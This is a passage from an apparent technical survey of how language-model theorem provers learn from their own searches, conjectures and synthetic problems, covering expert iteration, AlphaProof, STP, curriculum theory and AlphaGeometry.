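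Unlike in Hex, no program can list all the possible moves, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. The search therefore depends on the model to suggest moves. One problem, adapted from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), asks for a proof of an inequality about a triangle's side lengths $a$, $b$ and $c$. The model proved it with one tactic, `nlinarith`, which searches for proofs of inequalities automatically but here needed extra facts as input. The model supplied the facts that squares such as $(b-a)^2$ and $(c-b)^2$ are never negative.

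Suppose a proof needs eight tactics and the model proposes each correct one 10% of the time. A proof sampled from start to finish then succeeds once in 100 million attempts on average. Sampling 4,096 tactics allows 512 attempts, which together have about a one in 200,000 chance of success. A search that samples eight tactics per state has a 57% chance of finding the correct one at each step, and so a 1.1% chance of finding all eight if it always expands the right state. It may miss those states, however, because eight tactics per state lead to about two million states after seven steps, and the same number of tactics lets the search expand only 512.

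### Estimating how much of the proof is left

At first, the program ranked states by the total log-probability of the tactics that led to them. Polu and colleagues then trained the model to estimate how many more tactics a proof would need. The model chooses among eleven buckets: 0 for a goal it expects to remain unproved, 1 for more than 20 tactics, and 2 to 10 for progressively shorter proofs. If $p_b$ is the probability it gives to bucket $b$, the value of a goal $g$ is

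$$v(g)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=0}^{10} b\,p_b(g),$$

which is 1 when the model is sure that a very short proof exists and 0 when it expects none. The program expands the state with the highest value.

The training examples come from successful searches. Proved goals are labelled with the length of their proof, and goals that the search visited but did not prove go into bucket 0. Some of the bucket 0 labels are wrong, because the search may have abandoned a provable goal.

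With this estimate and some training on its own proofs, the model proved 56.3% of held-out library theorems with one search per theorem, up from 46.7%. With a simpler estimate, of whether the search would prove the goal at all, it proved 55.6%.

### Pooling proofs and starting again

Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. Search for proofs with the current model, usually once per statement.
2. Add the tactics from every proof found to a pool from all rounds so far, and remove duplicates.
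3. Do the same for the proof-size examples, keeping the shortest known proof of each goal.
4. Fine-tune the same starting model on the pool, together with tactics from human-written proofs, for one pass.

The starting model has learned from human proofs but not from any of its own. Because the pool keeps proofs from earlier rounds, a proof found only in the second round is still in the training data for the ninth model. Polu and colleagues also found that removing duplicates across rounds was important for keeping the loop stable.

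### Library theorems, with and without retraining

They first ran the loop on about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. After eight rounds, the model proved 62.6% of the held-out theorems with one search each, up from 56.3%. With 64 searches each, it proved 75.8%, up from 72.0%. The gain shrank with more searches, whereas in many of the RL runs described earlier it became a loss. The number of training theorems proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476, and the average proof shortened from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. By the end, the model had generated more than 90% of its own training data.

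The control run kept searching with the first model and never retrained it. Expert iteration proved more held-out theorems, but it also used more compute for retraining and for searching for proofs of the training theorems. Polu and colleagues therefore estimated how the control would do if it spent all of that compute on more searches for proofs of the held-out theorems. They extrapolated by fitting a curve to the control's results and shifting it, without running the extra searches. Expert iteration still did better than this estimate, and its results improved faster as compute increased.

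### Inequalities at seven depths

The library experiment can't show whether the loop works without human proofs, since the model had already trained on human proofs of the same 25,000 theorems. For a cleaner test, the researchers wrote a program that generates inequalities. It starts from well-known results, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and combines them. For example, adding $2ab\le a^2+b^2$ to $2cd\le c^2+d^2$ gives

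$$2ab+2cd\le a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2 .$$

The depth is the number of combinations, from 0 to 6. A second setting, with eight levels, controls how complicated the expressions inside the inequalities are. Each pair of settings has 100 statements, which makes 5,600 in all and 800 at each depth. The model was given no proofs of these statements, but it did train on proofs of 100 separate inequalities of depth 1, which gave it a start on this kind of problem.

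In each round, the loop searched once for a proof of each inequality and each library theorem. It eventually proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at depth 6, while the control, which repeated the searches without retraining, proved none.

Six successes are few, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If retraining made no difference, all six would fall in the same run only about 3% of the time. Polu and colleagues go further and conclude that repeated search could not prove statements at depth 6 at all. If this experiment also ran for eight rounds, the control made 6,400 searches at that depth, but only eight per statement. Even if the first model could prove each of those six statements in 5% of searches, it would miss all six about 9% of the time. The control also used less compute. With the compute that expert iteration used to search for proofs of library theorems, it could have searched for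 a proof of each inequality five to six times as often. The researchers did not adjust for this, although they had done so for mathlib.

### Where the out-of-reach proofs come from

Expert iteration has three ways to produce training data that a single policy would not find by sampling whole proofs. Search uses extra computation on each theorem and can return to a promising state after a failed tactic. Pooling collects successful proofs from several models, including some that no later model finds again. Training on easier proofs makes the necessary tactics more probable, so the next search can prove harder theorems. In the example of eight tactics, raising the probability of each from 10% to 20% raises the chance of sampling all eight from 1.1% to 23%.

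The control isolates the effect of retraining as a whole. Both runs used the same kind of search and counted a theorem as proved if any round had proved it, so neither search nor repeated attempts can explain the difference between them. The experiment doesn't measure how much search contributes, because no run sampled whole proofs without it, or how much pooling old proofs in the training data helps, because no run trained on the latest round alone.

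Retraining also changes several things at once, since the model learns from new tactics, estimates proof size better, and trains further on library theorems. The result at depth 6 is what one would expect if proofs at depths 2 to 5 served as stepping stones, but Polu and colleagues did not test this directly by removing those depths and checking whether the model still reached depth 6.

### Competition problems and what people supplied

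Their final target was miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in Lean with 244 problems for validation and 244 for testing. Library theorems are poor practice for such problems, so the researchers translated 327 exercises into Lean by hand, without proofs. Most came from textbooks for school competitions. They added these to the library theorems and the inequalities, and ran eight searches on each exercise per round. These are the results on the test problems:

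| Model | mathlib, 1 search | mathlib, 64 searches | miniF2F, 1 search | miniF2F, 64 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 56.5% | 73.7% | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| Loop on library theorems | 63.0% | 77.1% | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| Loop on all three sets | 62.9% | 76.3% | 29.6% | 36.6% |

With 64 searches per problem, the full loop proved seven more miniF2F problems than the first model and three more than the loop on library theorems alone. The gains were larger on the validation problems, where the first model proved 41.2%, the library-only loop 44.1% and the full loop 47.3%. By the end, the full loop had proved only 100 of the 327 exercises. Polu and colleagues suggest that the exercises included too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

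The full run took about 2,000 days of computing on a single A100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Each search took about six minutes. At about 33,200 searches per round over eight rounds, searching for training proofs would account for about 1,100 of those days.

Nobody supplied the model with Lean proofs of the 5,600 inequalities or the 327 exercises. But people had written the 327 formal statements, the 100 seed proofs, and the library proofs that stayed in the training data throughout. They also chose the generator's starting inequalities and the rules for combining them. Writing a formal statement takes much less work than writing a formal proof, so the method reduces the human labour per theorem, but someone still has to choose statements at the right levels of difficulty.

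### Why easier problems helped here

Training on easier problems helped Polu and colleagues' model solve harder ones, but Qu and colleagues found that adding them hindered their model on the hard ones. Two differences between the problem sets could explain this. The inequalities got harder in small steps, while Qu and colleagues' mixture had a wide gap between its easy and hard problems. The inequalities also shared proof steps. Undoing the last combination in a depth-6 inequality typically leaves a depth-5 inequality and a basic one, although Lean's simplifier may have rearranged the terms, making it hard to see where the two were combined. Competition problems can have less in common, and one in geometry may share nothing with one in number theory.

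In GRPO, updates from easy problems can outweigh those from hard ones. But in Polu and colleagues' loop, a duplicate proof of an easy theorem adds nothing to the training pool, so a rare proof of a hard theorem keeps more of its weight.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate these explanations, because it used GRPO throughout and varied only the size of the steps in difficulty. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained to multiply two numbers of equal length, with a reward for the exact product. Training on five-digit numbers alone left accuracy at zero for all 1,000 updates. With a mixture of all lengths from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length began to improve soon after accuracy on the previous one, and the model eventually solved some nine-digit problems. With only three, six and nine digits,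 progress stalled for a long time between lengths, and accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero.

Easier problems can therefore help under GRPO too, and the size of the gaps matters even when the problems share a method. The evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, about shared steps, is weaker and comes mainly from Qu and colleagues' experiment with one easy and one hard problem.

### What theory adds

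Huang, Wen and colleagues also explain these results mathematically. In their model, a problem of length $L$ requires $L$ operations in the right order. The policy can already perform each operation and has to learn which one comes next. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct next step minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate is about $\Delta^L$, and the policy gradient is proportional to

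$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

The first factor makes the signal from long problems tiny until the steps are reliable, and the second makes the signal from short problems fade once the policy has mastered them. At $\Delta=0.8$, problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps have success rates of 33%, 3.5% and 0.004%. If training on the short problems raises $\Delta$ to 0.95, the rates become 77%, 46% and 10%. These figures use the same $\Delta$ for every length, whereas in the model $\Delta$ is smaller for longer problems. If the lengths are close enough together, the next length starts to provide a signal before the previous one stops, but if they are far apart, training goes through a long plateau. In a simulation with lengths of 5, 15 and 45, progress on each length led to progress on the next, but with lengths of 5 and 35, the success rate on the longer problems stayed near zero.

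Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, prove how much work shared steps can save. Their problems consist of $T$ steps, each of which applies the same unknown rule to the current state. The base model can solve short blocks of $B$ steps but almost never a whole problem. Their algorithm samples answers to the first block until the verifier accepts the state at its end, then repeats the process from that state for each following block. It then trains on the blocks and joins the short-range models this produces, with extra training on blocks these models get wrong so that errors don't accumulate.

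If the base model solves a block of ten steps once in ten attempts, it solves ten blocks in a row about once in ten billion. Working block by block takes about ten attempts per block, or a hundred short attempts in total. In general, the number of attempts needed depends on the base model's coverage of blocks rather than its coverage of whole problems, which can be exponentially worse. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, because the verifier provides extra information by checking the state at the end of every block. The proof also assumes that each step is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the next input.

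Choosing well among existing problems saves fewer rollouts. In the first paper of the series, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner concentrates on problems that its current model gets wrong. This reduces the number of rollouts from roughly $dC/\varepsilon$ to $dC+d/\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient for whole answers, $d$ measures the complexity of the set of possible models and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. High accuracy then takes far fewer rollouts, but the learner still needs the initial $dC$. If the base model finds a correct answer once in a million attempts, the learner still has to make those million attempts.

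The inequalities suit this theory of composition unusually well because, once a tactic has undone one combination, Lean can check a proof of each part separately. In most mathematics, nobody knows in advance where to divide a proof, so the prover has to invent useful intermediate claims. Polu and colleagues' model could do this, but its claims were usually shallow and rarely changed the structure of the proof. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) adds another condition, proving that outcome rewards can teach a chain of steps efficiently if getting an intermediate step right clearly improves the chance of final success. Without that advantage, training may settle on a worse way of combining the steps.

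None of this requires presenting the problems in order of difficulty. Polu and colleagues searched for proofs of every statement in every round, so the order in which the model learned from them depended on which searches succeeded. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse repeated fine-tuning on verified answers, where a better model gets more answers accepted and so has more data for the next round. They prove a better guarantee for training from easy to hard than for a fixed mixture, provided that the difficulty levels are moderately far apart, there are enough samples, and the initial model is neither too weak nor too strong. A better guarantee does not ensure better results, however, and *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage over random order in controlled reasoning tasks,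 for either fine-tuning or RL. Having problems of intermediate difficulty probably matters more than the order in which the model sees them.

The evidence that graded difficulty and shared steps help is therefore good for tasks where a harder problem is just a longer one. Huang, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in practice may also need skills that rarely occur in easy ones, a case their theory does not cover. Even when a set of statements is finely graded by success rate, a model may be unable to learn the missing skill from any of them.

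### Provers since 2022

Polu and colleagues thought their model's main limitation was that it could not reliably chain more than two or three non-trivial steps. Current systems far exceed that limit. PutnamBench contains 672 Lean problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition, and these are much harder than most of miniF2F. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several provers that had solved all 672 by the end of September 2026.

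*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, and a third, Aristotle, that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. For dimension 8, it started from a plan prepared by humans. Ju and colleagues' system solved a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 2014 and verified the proof in Lean with almost no human involvement.

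We can't tell from these results how much of the progress came from expert iteration. Ju and colleagues' system, for example, used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 and a search engine for published theorems to find a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A second agent then translated that proof into Lean and filled in the gaps.

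## Formal mathematics: statements written by machines

Polu and colleagues got their statements from people and from a program that combined known inequalities. People translate problems into Lean slowly, and a program with fixed rules produces only one kind of statement. A language model can supply many more statements by translating problems from ordinary language, writing variants of a hard theorem or inventing conjectures.

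### A million problems, eighty million statements

Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model to turn AlphaProof's roughly one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, a process called autoformalisation. There are so many statements because the model wrote several versions of each problem and translated the collection again as it improved.

To train the translator, experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini wrote similar explanations for more of the translations, which brought the training set to about 7,000 examples. The translator then translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and AlphaProof, run with little compute, tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the correct one. As in the STaR loop, the translations that passed this check joined the training set,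 which grew to about 70,000 examples.

The translator was right on 60% of 50 test problems from the IMO, with 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. Many of the 80 million statements must therefore differ in meaning from the original problems, and some must be false.

AlphaProof can also learn from false statements. For each attempt, a scheduler randomly chooses whether the prover tries to prove the statement or its negation. Lean checks a disproof the same way it checks a proof, and the prover trains on both. Once the prover has disproved a statement, the scheduler never picks that statement again.

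According to Hubert and colleagues, the scheduler also adjusts difficulty by weighting statements. A statement gets a weight of 1 if it is new or the prover solves it only some of the time, 0.1 if the prover keeps failing to prove it, and 0.001 if the prover has proved it twelve times in a row. Each recent failure also increases the search budget for the next attempt by 17%, up to a limit. Dynamic filtering, by comparison, drops a group of attempts that all fail and gives the problem no extra help next time.

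DeepMind calls the training reinforcement learning, but the network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs, as in expert iteration. It learns to predict their tactics and to estimate how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both predictions to look for further proofs. By the end of training, the network could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulated steps of search on each. Earlier versions did not reach that level at any search budget tested, including much larger ones.

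Translating the training problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one TPU, Google's own AI chip, running for a day). The main training took less, about 80,000 TPU-days.

### A curriculum for one theorem

When search fails on a problem, AlphaProof can train again for that problem alone. Gemini writes variants of the problem, guided by examples from a set of 791 problem-variant pairs. The variants include special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. Another program systematically changes the assumptions and the goal. Gemini then writes variants of the most promising ones for up to 15 rounds, which yields hundreds of thousands of statements for a single problem.

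Rute (2024), writing on the Lean community's forum, relays simple examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might first try to prove a statement for a special case, such as even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound.

A copy of the trained network then runs the usual loop on the target and its variants until it proves the target. Gemini's variants don't have to be labelled as true or false or rated for difficulty, because the prover's attempts show which ones it can learn from. The table gives the share of problems solved on three benchmarks that AlphaProof had not trained on.

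| Method | Computing per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The largest runs on variants solved roughly 37 more of the 258 IMO problems than the longer search did, with about 21 of those in algebra, 11 in number theory and 5 in combinatorics. Later provers have beaten the Putnam score, but the comparison between methods is still useful.

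The runs on variants, however, used 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as the longer search. Extending the search from two minutes to twelve hours, a factor of 360, had added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems, or a little over four points for each tenfold increase. If scores had kept rising at that rate, a thousand times as much search would have reached about 56% and 53%, only two or three points below the results with variants.

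Extending a search usually brings diminishing returns, so the variants probably contributed more than that. Hubert and colleagues also found that the results depended on the quality and number of the variants, which would be hard to explain if extra computing alone had produced the gain. But they report no search of comparable size, so we can't tell how many of the 37 problems a longer search alone would have solved.

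The method is also extremely expensive. At 500 TPU-days per problem, the IMO benchmark alone took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than AlphaProof's main training.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of training on variants of each problem. The three included the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers and AlphaProof tried to disprove the resulting statements. Within ten minutes per candidate, it eliminated 99% and 98% of the wrong answers on two of the problems it later proved, but only 7% on the hardest.

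### One model that sets problems and proves them

AlphaProof's variants are easier versions of a target theorem. *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) instead starts from theorems that the prover can already prove and makes them harder. One language model acts as both the conjecturer, which writes new statements, and the prover, which tries to prove them.

The conjecturer's prompt contains a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in that proof. For instance, the model started from the fact that $1+x^2\le(1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 and produced the conjecture that $(1+x)^{2n}\ge 1+x^n$ for every whole number $n\ge1$. The conjecture is harder but can be proved with a similar technique, by expanding the power and using the fact that $x$ isn't negative.

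In each round, the prover makes 32 attempts at every conjecture and at every statement in a fixed dataset that it has not yet proved. There are never more conjectures than unproved statements, so the conjectures take at most half of the attempts. The prover then trains on its correct proofs, leaving out those of statements that it proves at least half the time. The conjecturer trains on its own successful conjectures, which have to meet three conditions:

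1. The prover succeeded in between one and eight of its 32 attempts.
2. The proof uses the lemma in the prompt.
3. The conjecture isn't among the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement.

The last condition is there because a long statement with a short proof is often a simple fact in a complicated form.

A further step reweights the conjectures to keep their topics varied. Each unproved statement in the dataset adds weight to the conjecture most similar to it, as measured by the model's hidden states, and a cap limits the weight of any one conjecture. If a third of the unproved statements concern number theory, conjectures in number theory should get about a third of the weight.

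### Why a barely provable conjecture helps

Dong and Ma measured how little a model can learn from the original statements in an experiment with Isabelle, another formal language for proofs. After the model had proved 11.4% of the dataset, it made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000 statements, and 131 succeeded, about one in 19,000. Even if every success was on a different statement, the model proved fewer than 0.2% of those statements. By contrast, it proved at least 47% of its own conjectures.

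Proofs of conjectures are useful for training if they contain steps that also appear in proofs of the original statements. Suppose a theorem requires three unusual tactics, and the model has a 5% chance of proposing each at the right moment. Ignoring the other steps, it proves the theorem once in 8,000 attempts on average, so it has a 0.4% chance of finding a proof in 32 attempts. For a conjecture that requires only one of those tactics, that chance is 81%. If training on several such conjectures raises the chance of proposing each tactic to 30%, the model proves the theorem in 2.7% of attempts and has a 58% chance of finding a proof in 32.

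The model would learn less from an easier conjecture, because a proof that it finds in 30 of 32 attempts consists mostly of steps it already takes reliably. It learns nothing from a conjecture it never proves. The conjecturer therefore has to produce harder conjectures as the prover improves, and the reward makes it do so, because conjectures that become easy are no longer selected for the training data.

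The prover found each proof of this kind within 32 attempts, so no single one is a discovery at that budget. Discoveries can only come over many rounds, when the prover proves a theorem that the original model would almost never have proved. The argument also fails for a tactic that the model never proposes, because no conjecture that depends on that tactic would ever count as provable.

### STP against a fixed set of statements

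The main experiment used Lean and LeanWorkbook, a dataset of about 89,000 statements. The model started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which He and colleagues also used for their reward for rare proofs. Over 48 rounds, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, and proved 28.5% of the statements in the dataset.

Dong and Ma compare this with 13.2%, the best earlier result from expert iteration. That figure comes from another team's prover, so the doubling doesn't measure what the conjecturer contributed. Their own controls are more informative. STP made 32 attempts at each original statement and spent the other half of its attempts on conjectures. Expert iteration from the same model made 64 attempts at each original statement, but proved fewer of them for the same number of generated proofs. An improved version of expert iteration narrowed the gap but didn't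 close it. In the Isabelle experiment, they continued from two STP checkpoints with expert iteration, and both runs progressed more slowly than STP.

STP also did better on problems outside the dataset. With 128 attempts at each miniF2F problem, the starting model proved 50.4% of them, and the model trained with STP on LeanWorkbook alone proved 57.2%. With 3,200 attempts, the figures were 53.3% and 61.1%. The lead grew from 6.8 to 7.8 points, whereas in many of the RL runs described earlier the base model had caught up after a few hundred attempts. This is good evidence that training on generated problems can enable a model to prove new problems, not just to prove the same ones more reliably.

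Some of the benefit comes directly from the conjectures' proofs. Leaving these proofs out of the last stage of training lowered the final model's score with 128 attempts from 61.2% to 58.3%. (That model's training also included miniF2F's validation problems.) Most of the improvement remained, perhaps because the conjectures had already helped the prover find more proofs of the original statements.

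### When proved theorems multiply

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study when such a loop can keep going. They model all theorems as nodes in a graph, where two theorems are connected only if every prover of the type under study has similar success rates on both. The conjecturer moves from a theorem to a random neighbour.

Their result rests on five assumptions:

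1. The loop starts with some theorems whose proofs are known.
2. Training on a collection of proved theorems gives a prover that succeeds with probability at least $p$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that collection.
3. Success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most $p/2$.
4. The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite, and every finite group of theorems has many lines leading out of it.

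The loop works because of the second and third assumptions together. If the prover succeeds on a theorem with probability $p$, it succeeds on each neighbour with probability at least $p/2$. That is high enough to find a proof by sampling, and training on the new proofs raises the success rate back to $p$. The next round can then move on to the neighbours of those theorems.

The fifth assumption determines how fast the collection grows. For any finite group of theorems, add up the number of lines at each one. The total must be at most $\kappa$ times the number of lines that leave the group, where $\kappa$ is a constant. If $\varepsilon<1/(2\kappa^2)$, then with high probability the number of theorems that the prover can prove after round $t$ is at least

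$$c\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t},$$

where $c$ depends on the starting collection. The base of the power is greater than 1, so growth is exponential.

In an infinite tree where every theorem has three neighbours, $\kappa=3$ is enough, so the prover may fail on at most 5.6% of its training theorems. At $\varepsilon=1\%$, the guaranteed number of theorems rises by about 10% per round and doubles in a little over seven rounds. If the theorems lie along a single line instead, only two connections lead out of any unbroken stretch, however long it is, so no constant $\kappa$ works and the prover can add at most two theorems per round.

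The argument depends mostly on the assumptions about training and neighbours. The second assumption is that the prover can learn any collection of theorems once it has their proofs, without needing more examples as the theorems get harder. The third is that no small change to a theorem calls for an idea the prover lacks. Such changes are the central difficulty of hard exploration, so the result explains how progress spreads when there are no such gaps, but it can't show that mathematics has none.

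### Many theorems, few ideas

A prover could also satisfy the theorem's condition of exponential growth just by learning to verify ever longer sums, which would teach it nothing important. Chen and Li therefore propose counting the theorems within a small number $\tau$ of steps from those the prover can prove, which are roughly the theorems it could reach with a little reasoning. A thousand theorems clustered in one part of the graph have fewer such neighbours than a thousand spread across it.

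The prover's reach is hard to measure directly, so they introduce a diversity score for the training theorems. Suppose $\mu$ is the distribution of these theorems, and let each one take $\tau$ random steps through the graph. If $\mu_\tau(x)$ is the resulting probability of theorem $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is its share of a very long random walk, the score is

$$\text{Div}_\tau(\mu)=\left(\sum_x\frac{\mu_\tau(x)^2}{\pi(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

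The score is 1 when the walk has spread over the whole graph in proportion to $\pi$. If the graph consists of two equal clusters with almost no lines between them, a training set spread evenly over one cluster scores about one half. Chen and Li prove that a high score guarantees a large number of theorems within $\tau$ steps if the prover has learned most of its training set.

They also design a conjecturer that chooses among a theorem's neighbours to raise this score. In one type of graph, each cluster has $M$ theorems, and each theorem links to $r$ other clusters. With $M=1{,}000$ and $r=5$, a random step leaves the cluster 0.5% of the time, while the improved conjecturer leaves it about 83% of the time. In practice, the conjecturer would first need a way to identify which theorems are neighbours. Chen and Li suggest learning a numerical representation of theorems from random walks, but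 those walks also need a way to generate neighbours.

### False statements, narrow topics and padding

Many of the statements that STP failed to prove have no proof. Dong and Ma checked a random sample of 20 by hand and found that only seven were provable, although 16 were accurate translations. Often the fault was in the source, which omitted a condition such as $a,b,c>0$ or was a fragment of a longer argument. In one mistranslation, the product of $x$ and $y$ had become `xy`, which Lean reads as a separate variable.

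Even seven may be an overcount. One of them contains the $n$th root of $n!$, written as a power with exponent `1 / n`. Lean rounds that exponent down to 0 when $n$ is a whole number above 1, so the statement reduces to $n<(1+1/n)^n$, which is false for $n=3$.

From the hand check, Dong and Ma estimate that between 39% and 69% of LeanWorkbook is provable. Late in training, then, about two thirds of the attempts at unproved statements had no chance of success. These made up a third of all STP's attempts, but would make up about two thirds in ordinary expert iteration, which attempts only unproved statements. Some of STP's advantage may therefore come from avoiding unprovable statements rather than from solving hard exploration. AlphaProof addresses this more directly by trying to disprove statements, removing the false ones and learning from them.

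A conjecturer can also end up producing conjectures on only a narrow range of topics. In early STP experiments, most conjectures became exercises in algebraic manipulation even when the prompt contained number theory, partly because LeanWorkbook has so many inequalities. Dong and Ma therefore added the weighting by similarity and limited how often any one lemma could appear in the prompts. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) still lists the narrowing of topics among STP's problems, along with unstable training as the mixture of problems changes. The weighting also ties the conjectures to the topics of the original dataset, which limits how far the loop can move beyond what people chose to include.

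Artificial complexity is harder to prevent, because a low success rate can't be used to tell why a statement is difficult. If a conjecture joins four unrelated facts and the prover gets each right 60% of the time, it proves the whole conjecture in 13% of attempts. The conjecture then earns the same reward as one that requires a new idea and is proved equally often. Practice on the first kind may make the prover more reliable, but it doesn't teach a new technique.

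One of Dong and Ma's sample outputs shows how this can look. It assumes that $a+b+c=1$ and asks, among other things, for a proof that

$$\frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2}+\frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2}+\frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2}\ \ge\ \frac34 .$$

Every fraction on the left equals 1, so the claim is only that 3 is at least 3/4. STP's length filter is meant to remove statements like this, but it always removes the worst fifth, even if half of the conjectures are padded. Chen and Li report that Minimo, an earlier system that learned from its own conjectures, also produced longer and more complicated statements instead of deeper ones.

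### Self-made problems without a proof checker

Outside formal mathematics, a model can write its own problems just as easily, but something other than a proof checker has to check the answers. In some subjects, a calculation can do this. Hubert and colleagues mention a method that trains a model on simplified versions of a difficult integral and checks the results numerically. This check has much of Lean's strength because it doesn't rely on the model's own judgment, and comparing two numbers is easy even when the integration is hard.

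Programs are a less certain case. *Learning to Solve and Verify* presents Sol-Ver, in which one language model writes both the code and the tests, and improvements in each are meant to help the other. Running the code is objective, but the model supplies the expected results. If it treats 1 as a prime number, it may write a program that gives 78 as the sum of the primes below 20 and a test that expects 78. The program would pass the test, and training would reinforce the mistake. The paper warns that simple ways of generating training data let errors accumulate.

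Hubert and colleagues also mention a method that uses no answer key and rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. This can make a model more consistent on problems that it usually gets right, but it hinders discovery. If one rollout in sixteen is correct and the others mostly agree on a wrong answer, the correct one gets no reward and the error becomes more common, whereas a proof checker would reward only the correct one.

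*Opensir* describes a model that invents mathematics problems as a teacher and solves them as a student, without external supervision. Its rewards, much like STP's, favour problems that are suitably difficult and cover different concepts. STP, however, counts a conjecture as difficult but solvable only after Lean has accepted a proof. Without such a check, a challenging problem is hard to distinguish from a badly posed one, because a model may give inconsistent answers to both.

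## Building problems backwards from their solutions

A model that invents a problem usually has to solve it before anyone knows the right answer. A program can avoid this by writing down a solution first and then constructing a problem that has that solution, so nobody has to search for the answer.

### Integrals made by differentiating

Take the function

$$F(x)=\arcsin(4x^4-14x^3+x^2).$$

The chain rule gives its derivative, and multiplying out the square under the root turns that into

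$$F'(x)=\frac{16x^3-42x^2+2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8+112x^7-204x^6+28x^5-x^4+1}} .$$

To integrate this expression, a solver has to recognise that the polynomial under the root is 1 minus a perfect square. The commercial packages Mathematica and Matlab both failed to find the integral, although Mathematica succeeded once someone had written the square out. The program that generated the problem only had to differentiate the solution, using fixed rules that work on any function of this kind.

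In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) generated 40 million random functions, differentiated each one, and trained a small network to produce $F$ from $F'$. Every pair is correct by construction. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers supplied by a program, so the model learns just as much from a problem it would fail a billion times in a row.

On 500 new problems made the same way, the model found a correct integral for 98.4% when allowed one answer per problem and 99.6% when allowed fifty. Mathematica, with 30 seconds per problem, solved 84.0%. The comparison favours the model, because the test problems came from the same generator as its training data.

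### Auxiliary points in geometry

Proofs in olympiad geometry often depend on an auxiliary construction, such as an extra point that the problem doesn't mention. There are infinitely many points to choose from, so this is a hard exploration problem. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, learned to add such points from theorems that a program had generated as follows:

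1. The program draws a random figure. It might start with a triangle $ABC$, add a point $H$ with $BH\perp AC$ and $CH\perp AB$, and then mark $D$ where $BH$ meets $AC$ and $E$ where $CH$ meets $AB$.
2. A symbolic engine applies rules of geometry and algebra until nothing new follows. One of its conclusions here is that $AH\perp BC$.
3. The program traces this conclusion back through the deductions and keeps only the premises that the proof used.
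4. It compares those premises with the conclusion. The statement $AH\perp BC$ involves only $A$, $B$, $C$ and $H$, so the program removes $D$ and $E$ from the problem and makes them the first steps of the proof.

The result is the theorem that a triangle's three altitudes meet in one point, with a proof that begins by constructing $D$ and $E$. These points help because $B$, $C$, $D$ and $E$ lie on one circle and $A$, $D$, $H$ and $E$ on another. The program added both points at random, before it had a theorem to prove. In the finished example that a model trains on, constructing them is the right first step towards a given goal. To avoid teaching useless steps, the program also tries leaving out auxiliary points and keeps the smallest proof that still works.

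Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion figures on 100,000 processors over three days. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million (9%) used auxiliary constructions. They trained a language model with 151 million parameters on the whole set and then on the 9 million alone. To solve a problem, the model proposes a construction, the engine deduces what it can, and the two continue in turn. These are the results on 30 problems from the IMO:

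| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with auxiliary constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the final training on those proofs | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

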